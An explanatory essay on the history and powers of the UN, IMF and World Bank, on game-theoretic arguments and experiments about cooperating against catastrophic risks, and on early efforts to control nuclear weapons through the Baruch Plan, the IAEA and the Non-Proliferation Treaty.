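# Post-war international institutions and whether catastrophic and existential risks call for new global bodies

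## What is the postwar order, and what was it built to do?

The postwar order is the set of organisations and treaties that governments have built since 1944 around the United Nations (UN) and two financial institutions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The founders had lived through two world wars and a worldwide depression, and wanted to prevent either from happening again. Governments and scholars now ask whether this order can cope with dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or end its future, such as nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Some would reform the existing bodies, and others would create new ones.

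### What had gone wrong before

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, opened in 1920 with a voting rule that made action very hard. Almost every decision of its Council, a small executive body, or its Assembly, where all members sat, needed the agreement of every state present, so a state could block a decision about its own conduct. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. The League's founding treaty also obliged members to protect one another's territory and independence against attack. American senators feared that this clause would take away Congress's power to declare war. The treaty won a majority in the Senate but not the necessary two-thirds, and the United States never joined the organisation that its own president, Woodrow Wilson, had proposed.

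Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. China asked the League for collective action, but Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League recommended sanctions but no military action. It expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Stalin resented the expulsion and later brought it up when he insisted on a broad veto at the UN. The League did settle some disputes, including one between Finland and Sweden, but mostly between smaller states. According to James, the wartime leaders concluded that the League had suffered from too many vetoes, the lack of any way to command a military response, the absence of the United States and the resentment of an expelled great power.

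The economic failures of the 1930s weighed as heavily on the founders of the postwar order. Governments had tried to protect jobs at home by raising tariffs, forming closed trading blocs and devaluing their currencies to undercut one another's exports. Other countries did the same in response, and all of them ended up poorer. Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, blamed these tactics for contributing to worldwide depression and even to war (*Closing address by Secretary of the Treasury Henry Morgenthau*, 1944). On this view, a stable system of money and trade would help keep the peace.

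### Three conferences

Morgenthau was speaking at Bretton Woods, a resort in New Hampshire where delegates from forty-four countries (forty-five by his count) met for three weeks in July 1944. The British economist John Maynard Keynes wanted a global central bank that would stand above governments. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a more modest common fund that members could draw on when they could not pay for their imports. The final agreement was much closer to White's plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* attributes this to American power, since the United States held more than 60 percent of the world's gold reserves.

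The IMF was created to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and lend to countries in short-term difficulty, and the World Bank to finance reconstruction and development. The Soviet Union sent delegates to the founding conference but joined neither institution. The exchange-rate system ended in 1971, when President Nixon stopped redeeming dollars for gold, but both institutions continued.

The United States and Britain held security talks at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944, first with the Soviet Union and then with China. The talks were split because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and Stalin did not want to negotiate alongside China, which was. The four powers agreed on the outline of the UN, with an assembly of all members and a small council in which the great powers would sit permanently. They could not agree on whether a great power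 should be able to veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese thought it should have to abstain, but the Soviets refused to accept this.

James shows that the political leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases, contrary to the common account that Stalin forced it on a reluctant West. They disagreed mainly over whether a permanent member could use its veto in a dispute to which it was a party, and some American leaders came to like the Soviet position that it could. Roosevelt worried that a dispute between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote. At Yalta in February 1945 the leaders compromised. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on peaceful settlement, but a permanent member would keep its veto over sanctions and force.

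Fifty states then met in San Francisco from 25 April to finish the Charter, the UN's founding treaty. The smaller ones attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia could accept it for military action, because the great powers would carry the burden of fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed a veto over whether the Council could even discuss a matter. The conference might have collapsed over this. Five days later an American envoy raised the point with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin called it insignificant and gave way.

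The great powers refused to give up their veto over action. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would wreck the Charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October.

In return for joining, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France each got a permanent seat on the Security Council and an assurance that the UN could never use force or sanctions against it. The Soviet Union also got separate General Assembly seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus). Britain and France could decide whether to place their colonies under UN supervision, and the United States could take charge of Pacific islands captured from Japan. The US Senate, which had kept the country out of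 the League of Nations, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

### Who was missing

Four African states took part at San Francisco: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Most of the rest of the continent was under colonial rule, according to the United Nations' history of those delegations. Ethiopia, which the League had failed to protect, pleaded for guarantees to small nations, and Egypt objected that the veto would let a power "sit both as judge and jury in its own case", but neither changed the voting rule.

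The British colonial government chose India's delegation to the conference. Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, of the Indian independence movement, protested outside, and a year later led India's delegation to the UN. The Philippines attended while still an American possession. In the Charter, colonial powers accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government in their territories, which helped prepare the way for decolonisation. However, the new states joined an organisation in which other countries already held the permanent seats.

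Hassane Cissé, a former deputy general counsel of the World Bank, argues in *Global Governance at a Crossroads* (2025) that the postwar order allocates authority according to economic, military and political power as it stood in 1945. This is close to literally true of the Security Council. Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in the early 1990s.

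### What the UN's organs can and cannot do

Only the Security Council can give states orders on peace and security. All UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 makes their Charter obligations override those in any other treaty. The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms.

Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Security Council can investigate a dispute, urge the parties to negotiate and recommend terms, but the parties do not have to comply. Under Chapter VII, once the Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order all members to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a state. If that is not enough, it can take military action.

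The founders expected members to make troops available to the Security Council, with a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs to direct them. The Cold War ended that plan. The committee was effectively defunct by 1948, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. Since then, the Council has had to rely on states willing to send forces.

A substantive decision of the Council needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. Article 27 is worded more strictly, requiring the "concurring votes" of all five, but in practice neither an abstention nor an absence blocks a decision. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when the Korean War began in 1950, and the other members passed resolutions on the war without it. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. The great powers declared in 1945 that whether a question counts as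 procedural is a substantive matter, so a permanent member could veto the classification and then the proposal. James notes that no such vote has arisen since 1959.

The Council therefore cannot coerce a permanent member, or any state that a permanent member chooses to protect. In 2022 Russia vetoed Council action over its invasion of Ukraine. Permanent members can also veto the admission of new members and the choice of Secretary-General, because both need the Council's recommendation.

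The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. Recommendations on important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Members loosened this rule in 1950 with a resolution that lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, including military ones, when a veto has blocked the Council. The Assembly's firmest power is over the UN's budget, which it approves and divides among the members. A state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies by a vote, without a new treaty.

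The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and may not take instructions from any government. Article 99 of the UN Charter gives the office one political power of its own, the right to bring to the Security Council any matter that the Secretary-General thinks may threaten peace. The Council does not have to act on it.

The specialised agencies, which include the World Health Organization, the IMF and the World Bank, handle health, money, aviation and much else. Each is a separate legal body with its own members, budget and governing board, and its own treaty determines what it can require of its members. The UN's Economic and Social Council may ask the agencies for reports and send them recommendations, and the General Assembly may comment on their administrative budgets, but neither can command them. Article 59 of the UN Charter allows the UN to start negotiations for new agencies where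 it sees a need. States can take legal disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose judgments bind the states in the case. If one of them refuses to comply, the other can turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

### War, catastrophe and extinction

Delegates signed the Charter just under three weeks before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Truman had learned of the bomb programme only after he became president that April. The drafters made the Council responsible for planning "the regulation of armaments" in general, but they did not plan for a single weapon that could destroy a city. The UN did not begin trying to control atomic energy until 1946.

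Researchers now group nuclear weapons with other risks under two headings. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide, but there is no agreed threshold for how serious the harm must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reports one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A passage of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in 2022 gives no number and refers to events that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back at the global scale.

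The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's people, which is well above the 10-million threshold but below the 10-percent one. Under the lower threshold, global catastrophes have happened within the last century or so, and existing agencies already have some experience of them. Almost nothing in modern times meets the higher threshold.

Existential risk is narrower. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The American statute covers only human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival from the capacity to sustain a civilisation and from people's meaningful control over their future. If a small group survived, humanity would not be extinct, but it might have permanently lost that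 capacity and control, a loss that a death toll would not measure.

By these standards, the war the founders feared met the lower thresholds for a global catastrophe but was not existential. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

Many catastrophic risks differ in kind as well as size from the dangers the Charter was written to address. Its enforcement procedure is meant for a government that attacks or threatens another. The Council identifies the offender and applies pressure until it stops. An asteroid or a natural pandemic has no offender. A laboratory accident may involve a handful of people with no hostile intent, and greenhouse gases come from ordinary lawful business in every country. Nuclear war between great powers does fit the Charter's idea of war, but the veto would block enforcement,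 and the harm would spread beyond the countries fighting. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed, though another team's model of a nuclear exchange produces less soot and milder effects.

The UN's founders could learn from the League of Nations' failure because they had survived it. Day (2024) points out in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’* that existential threats have by definition never occurred. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure and build new institutions.

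### A bargain or a constitution?

How far the UN can stretch to cover such dangers depends partly on what its founders created, and one reading is that they made a bargain among the victors. Connally implied as much during the debates when he said that the United States could simply ally itself with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". A history from the publisher Grove Atlantic describes the other governments at San Francisco as accepting "somewhat grudgingly" what the great powers had imposed. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that some form of veto was close to inevitable. James stresses how much could have gone differently, since France nearly declined its seat and Roosevelt for a while considered one for Brazil. But even he holds that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the Americans, the British and the Soviets.

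The other reading treats the Charter as a constitution for a world governed by rules. Its preamble opens with "We the peoples", echoing the US Constitution. Members accept the equality of states and a general ban on the use of force, and they place the Charter above their other treaties. Truman made the comparison at the closing session, predicting that the Charter, "like our own Constitution", would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". If the great powers had wanted only an alliance, they would not have needed an assembly in which Ethiopia could criticise them, or Stalin's concession on the right to discuss.

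Each reading fits a different part of the text. The rules on enforcement are a bargain, and they would make a weak constitution because they exempt the five strongest members. The rules on purposes, discussion and new agencies are much more open. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council may apply the phrase to dangers that nobody imagined in 1945, as long as no permanent member vetoes it. Amending the Charter also requires the consent of all five permanent members.

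## Why might catastrophic risks need international bodies at all?

The UN Charter may be broad enough to cover dangers that nobody imagined in 1945, but governments could also try to handle those dangers alone or in small groups. The main argument for an international body comes from the economics of global public goods, which are benefits that reach all countries whether or not they helped pay for them. Examples include a stable climate and freedom from smallpox.

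The economist Scott Barrett argues in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that each country has a reason to let others provide global public goods. Nobody can exclude a country that doesn't pay, and one country's use of the good leaves as much for everyone else. Governments solve the same problem at home by compulsion, using taxes and sometimes conscription to provide national defence. No authority can tax states, and states join treaties only if they choose to.

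### An example with ten states

Suppose each of ten equal states can adopt a protective measure that costs it 3 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone loses 2. If all ten act, each gains 7, but a state that does nothing while the other nine act gains 9. Whatever the others do, each state is better off by 2 if it does nothing. If they all reason this way, none of them acts and each forgoes the gain of 7, a situation game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

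States can escape it if each makes its own action depend on what the others do, and if the threat to stop is believable. Barrett thinks it often is between two countries. If the United States and Canada each clean up the Great Lakes only if the other does, neither has a reason to carry on alone. Among ten states the threat is much weaker. When one drops out, the remaining nine still gain 6 each by continuing and would get nothing if they stopped in protest, so the state that drops out can count on them to continue. The nine need a different penalty that hurts the defector more than it hurts them, and much of the work of designing a treaty is finding one.

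Barrett does not conclude that states should hand their sovereignty to a world government. Peoples want different things, and such a government would inevitably favour some over others.

### Whose effort counts

Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total effort of all states. Participation has to be wide but need not be universal, since Monaco and Montenegro, as the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the book, emit too little to matter. This kind of good calls for a treaty that divides up the work and has some means of keeping the large emitters in. In a chapter for the International Task Force, Barrett says that countries may find it easier to agree on a technology than on quantities, because once enough of them have adopted a new technology, it can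 be in the others' interest to follow without any enforcement.

Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one successful mission protects everyone. A good like this may need no international body. Suppose one of the ten states received 4 of the 10 units of benefit. It would pay the cost of 3 by itself, and the other nine would be protected for free. Barrett gives the polio vaccine as a real example, because the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost of developing it. Where no single state gains enough, several can pool their money, as the governments that founded the physics laboratory CERN did under a 1953 treaty.

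States capable of acting may each wait for another to pay. Iwry, in *Collective Action Problems in Planetary Defense*, observes that many countries say they are willing to cooperate against asteroids but few have made any commitment. Willingness would not be enough against the very largest asteroids, because the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) found no feasible way to deflect one more than a few kilometres across. Impacts of that size, though, are tens of millions of years apart.

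An outbreak that one country fails to detect or control can spread to all the others, however well they have prepared. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right tool for problems like this, because every country must take part and any country can decline to join. An organisation that sends money, laboratories and trained staff to the places that lack them is more useful, and rich countries have a selfish reason to fund it. Even that may not be enough. Smallpox eradication may have succeeded only because Sudan's civil war paused, and the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene in that war.

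Barrett's book also has a chapter on mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, shows why such agreements matter. According to the Global Priorities Project, one state could do it alone, others might try to reverse the effect, and no level of cooling is likely to suit every region. States therefore need a way to decide whether anyone may go ahead, and how far, rather than a way to persuade each other to contribute.

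Advanced AI falls into more than one of these classes. If one laboratory published a method for making AI systems safe, the whole world could use it, as with a vaccine. But preventing the release of a dangerous system depends on the least careful developer. A joint research institute might therefore be a good way to develop safety methods but do nothing to prevent a dangerous release.

This assumes that every country wants the good in question. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating worldwide bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods, when many people have no opinion on them and some expect to benefit from the research. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes that people collectively want from those that a moral theory recommends. The criticism applies equally to a halt on any risky but profitable technology. A state that refuses to join because it thinks the technology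 is safe disagrees about the benefit of a halt, so it is not free-riding, and a penalty for free-riders will not settle that disagreement.

### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

In the ten-state example, each measure helps a little, but some dangers have a threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. If states know where that threshold is and expect the others to do their share, each has a reason to do its own share, because its contribution may be the one that prevents the catastrophe.

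Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had 11 euros to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost 15 euros from the sum of their earnings and a separate fund. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then decided once how many chips to buy.

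One hundred students knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. An equal share cost each of them 6 euros, much less than the 15 at stake. The other four hundred knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had paid.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe, out of ten | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
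| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of escape. When the range was only slightly wider, no group escaped.

The theory predicts a break at this point. Suppose the range is R chips wide and the group is on course to reach the top of it. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, the price of the chip less the 5 cents it would have paid back. Holding it back also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, at an expected cost of 15/R euros. The saving exceeds this cost once R is greater than 15 divided by 0.95, or about 15.8. Holding back is therefore not worthwhile when the range is 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, but it is when the range is 140 to 160, which is 20 chips wide. *Climate negotiations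 under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same pair, found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not undermine cooperation in the same way.

If these results carry over to states, governments facing a known threshold need little more than a place to meet and agree on their shares, because fear of catastrophe will keep them to the agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, they need penalties for countries that don't do their share. Barrett and Dannenberg draw this conclusion and point to the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

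Real governments negotiate repeatedly and learn as they go, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Western Australia play over ten rounds, in groups of six who could see whether the others kept their word. When players knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could lie anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, only 30 percent of groups reached 120 dollars. That share rose to 70 percent when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to 108–132 dollars, but only to 40 percent when the warning was vaguer. Each condition had just ten groups, so even the larger rise could be due to chance.

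Groups can fail even when they know the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later online game with 750 people. Every group met a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64 percent met one that required three-quarters. Uncertainty also did less harm at the lower threshold, where 80 percent of groups still gave enough to reach its average value.

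People playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments, because they have equal resources, answer to no voters and cannot impose tariffs on one another. Hurlstone and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to match the sums in such games to the real costs of climate policy. But the games let the experimenter change one thing at a time. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the prices, the losses and the average threshold the same and varied only the width of the range, so they have good evidence that the width caused the collapse, though not of how wide a range would cause one among states.

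Their formula gives some reason for hope about the worst risks, because it implies that people can keep cooperating under more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. A government that fully counted the loss from human extinction should keep cooperating under far more uncertainty than a student with 15 euros at stake.

### The unborn, and no second attempt

Governments may give too little weight to preventing extinction, because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote or bargain. The Global Priorities Project describes the living as free-riding on these future people. It cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second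 war would end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years. The Global Priorities Project accepts that people can reasonably disagree with this view.

In the ten-state example, suppose that nine-tenths of the benefit goes to future people. Even if all ten states act, the people now living in each state give up 3 and receive only 1. A government that counts only its present citizens would refuse the treaty, and joining an international body with nine similar governments would not change that calculation. Future people would need something more, such as officials with a duty to represent them. However, the problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Governments also sometimes plan for distant generations, and some have assessed nuclear waste storage over periods of up to a million years.

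Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so governments have to prepare without that experience, and imagination does not easily replace it. The Global Priorities Project describes a 1992 study in which three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

Governments can still learn from near misses. For example, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct link after they had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*, an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord).

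### Would a few powers be enough?

That link connected two governments and needed no international organisation. The United States and Russia hold more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger from the largest possible war. Small groups can also more easily make threats that their members believe. In the ten-state example, any four states acting together would gain 1 each even if the other six did nothing. But those six would receive 4 each, so every member of the group would rather be one of the six.

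A deal among a few countries can also prepare the way for a wider one. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that a large emitter such as China or the United States may find it worthwhile to cut emissions once it is confident that enough others will. The two countries jointly announced climate targets in 2014, the year before the Paris conference. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, report that many observers saw this as an attempt to spur on less willing countries. They add that most experts think small groups and universal negotiations can work together.

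The Security Council's permanent members decide which UN peacekeeping operations to support and pay most of the cost. Barrett thinks this makes it easier to get peacekeepers sent, but the more the permanent members ask other countries to contribute, the more say those countries will want.

A deal among a few powers also protects the world only from dangers those powers can control. India and Pakistan have far smaller arsenals than the United States and Russia, yet in some models cited by the Global Priorities Project, a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though this estimate may be too pessimistic. Engineered pathogens are even harder to confine to a few states. When the Global Priorities Project wrote in 2017, making one that could threaten humanity's future was close to impossible. But the cost of the technology was falling fast, and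 the project expected that more states, and perhaps terrorist groups, might eventually be able to make one.

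## What did the attempt to control nuclear weapons achieve?

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so governments could still try to put the technology under an international body before a second country acquired it. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January, created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. It was to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from those that cheated. The Commission could only make proposals to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

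### Ownership instead of inspection

In March 1946, Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and a few other consultants drew up the first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the two officials who oversaw the work, rejected a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors. It argued that no inspectorate could keep up as long as countries ran their own uranium mines and plants in competition with one another.

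The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do research and operate safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have clear warning and plants on their own territory.

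The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, starting with what the authority needed to take control of raw materials. The drafters reassured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They also relied on the mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

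Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan and changed it. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded fixed penalties for violators and an end to the veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. He also wanted to leave more mining and refining to private companies.

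### What each side refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union refused to let foreigners inspect or manage anything on its territory before the Americans had disarmed, which the United States would not do until a working control system had opened the Soviet Union to inspection.

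*A forerunner of the NPT?* is an account of the talks by Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation. Both the American and Soviet governments had military reasons not to agree. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories secret to protect them from American bombers, and inspections that reassured the United States would also have revealed those locations.

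The order of the stages made this worse. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, told Truman that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal both its progress and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto and count it among Baruch's changes, but the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had also made raw materials the authority's first job.

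Baruch spent much of his effort on the formal veto, which probably mattered less. As Acheson and Wallace both objected, if a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could respond only by threatening war, which they could do under any Security Council voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to back down.

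Baruch forced a vote in the Commission on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not secure an agreement, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Kihss (1946) nevertheless called it a historic agreement in a newspaper report the next day, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The first Soviet reactor had started up a few days before the vote.

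In June 1947 Gromyko made a more substantial offer, under which an international commission with its own inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants in every country, check their accounts and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. He still insisted that the ban on weapons take effect before states concluded the agreement on inspection.

| | American plan, 1946 | Soviet plan, 1946 | Soviet plan, 1947 |
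|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | Each state | Each state |
| Who checks | The authority | Each state checks itself | International inspectors |
| When the bombs go | Last, once controls work | Within three months | Before inspections begin |
| Who acts against violators | The UN, with no veto | National courts | Security Council, with the veto |

The Western majority hardly discussed the 1947 offer and rejected it in April 1948 by 9 votes to 2. The Commission reported the next month that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

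### Was agreement ever within reach?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the attempt failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

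Zaidi and Dafoe think the attempt could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as two powers of equal strength, a Soviet Union content with junior status, or leaders much more worried about a long arms race. They add that this is a single case and that historians know far more about the American side than about the Soviet side.

Soviet documents have since revealed some of the reasoning behind the Soviet position. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Molotov, suggested in November 1946 that the position include permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, so his suggestion looks more like a reply to criticism than a change of mind. Forty years later, Gromyko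 said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

Goldschmidt is less sure that agreement was impossible. In June 1947 he wrote to colleagues in Paris that the Soviet inspection offer had raised the chance of agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He later wondered whether he had helped kill a unique opportunity. He did not think either power would have renounced the bomb, but he thought serious talks might have led to a treaty under which only two countries had nuclear weapons, both with small arsenals. He concedes that the Soviets may have made the offer only because they expected the West to refuse it.

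International ownership of atomic energy was almost certainly unachievable. A modest inspection treaty was also unlikely, but Western governments never tested whether the Soviet offer was sincere, and the Soviet Union never again proposed to open so much of its territory to inspection.

### A weaker agency and a treaty

By 1953 Britain had also tested a bomb, and the United States had tested a hydrogen device. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly that December, President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The United States was no longer asking countries to give up their weapons or plants. Twelve governments worked out the agency's statute in Washington in early 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being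 in July 1957.

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use it for military purposes. It has its own founding treaty and reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council. A board of governors, now with 35 member states, makes the agency's main decisions by vote, and no member has a veto. The agency's pool of donated fuel stayed small. At first, the agency could inspect only the plants and materials that a government had agreed to put under its safeguards.

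Atoms for Peace also spread skills and equipment that countries could use for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency much more to do. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material, but keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no penalties, and a member can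 leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from India, Israel and Pakistan. Goldschmidt finds this ironic because in 1948 he and his Western colleagues had called it completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce the bomb without assurance that all others would be prevented from making it. By 1986, 127 countries had renounced it without that assurance.

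The superpowers could agree on the NPT because it required so little of them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of work that includes proposals for an "IAEA for AI", Hatz (2025) reports the argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by keeping the bomb from anyone else. The earlier Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept the United States' lead in nuclear weapons.

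### How safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, compared with under 1 percent in nature, and bombs usually use uranium enriched far beyond 20 percent. Safeguards track these materials and the ordinary uranium that countries use to make them.

Each country first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants, then reports every change in its stocks. Inspectors compare these reports with the plants' records and with what they find when they count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples.

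In the basic calculation, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure. If a store begins with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30, it should hold 120. If it holds 119, one kilogram is "unaccounted for". The cause may be theft or diversion, but it may also be plutonium stuck in the pipes or a weighing error.

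Measurement errors matter most in big plants. If a factory that separates plutonium from used fuel handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, measurement error alone could explain a discrepancy of 80 kilograms. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the discrepancy in this plant would equal ten bombs' worth. Critics think even these amounts are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

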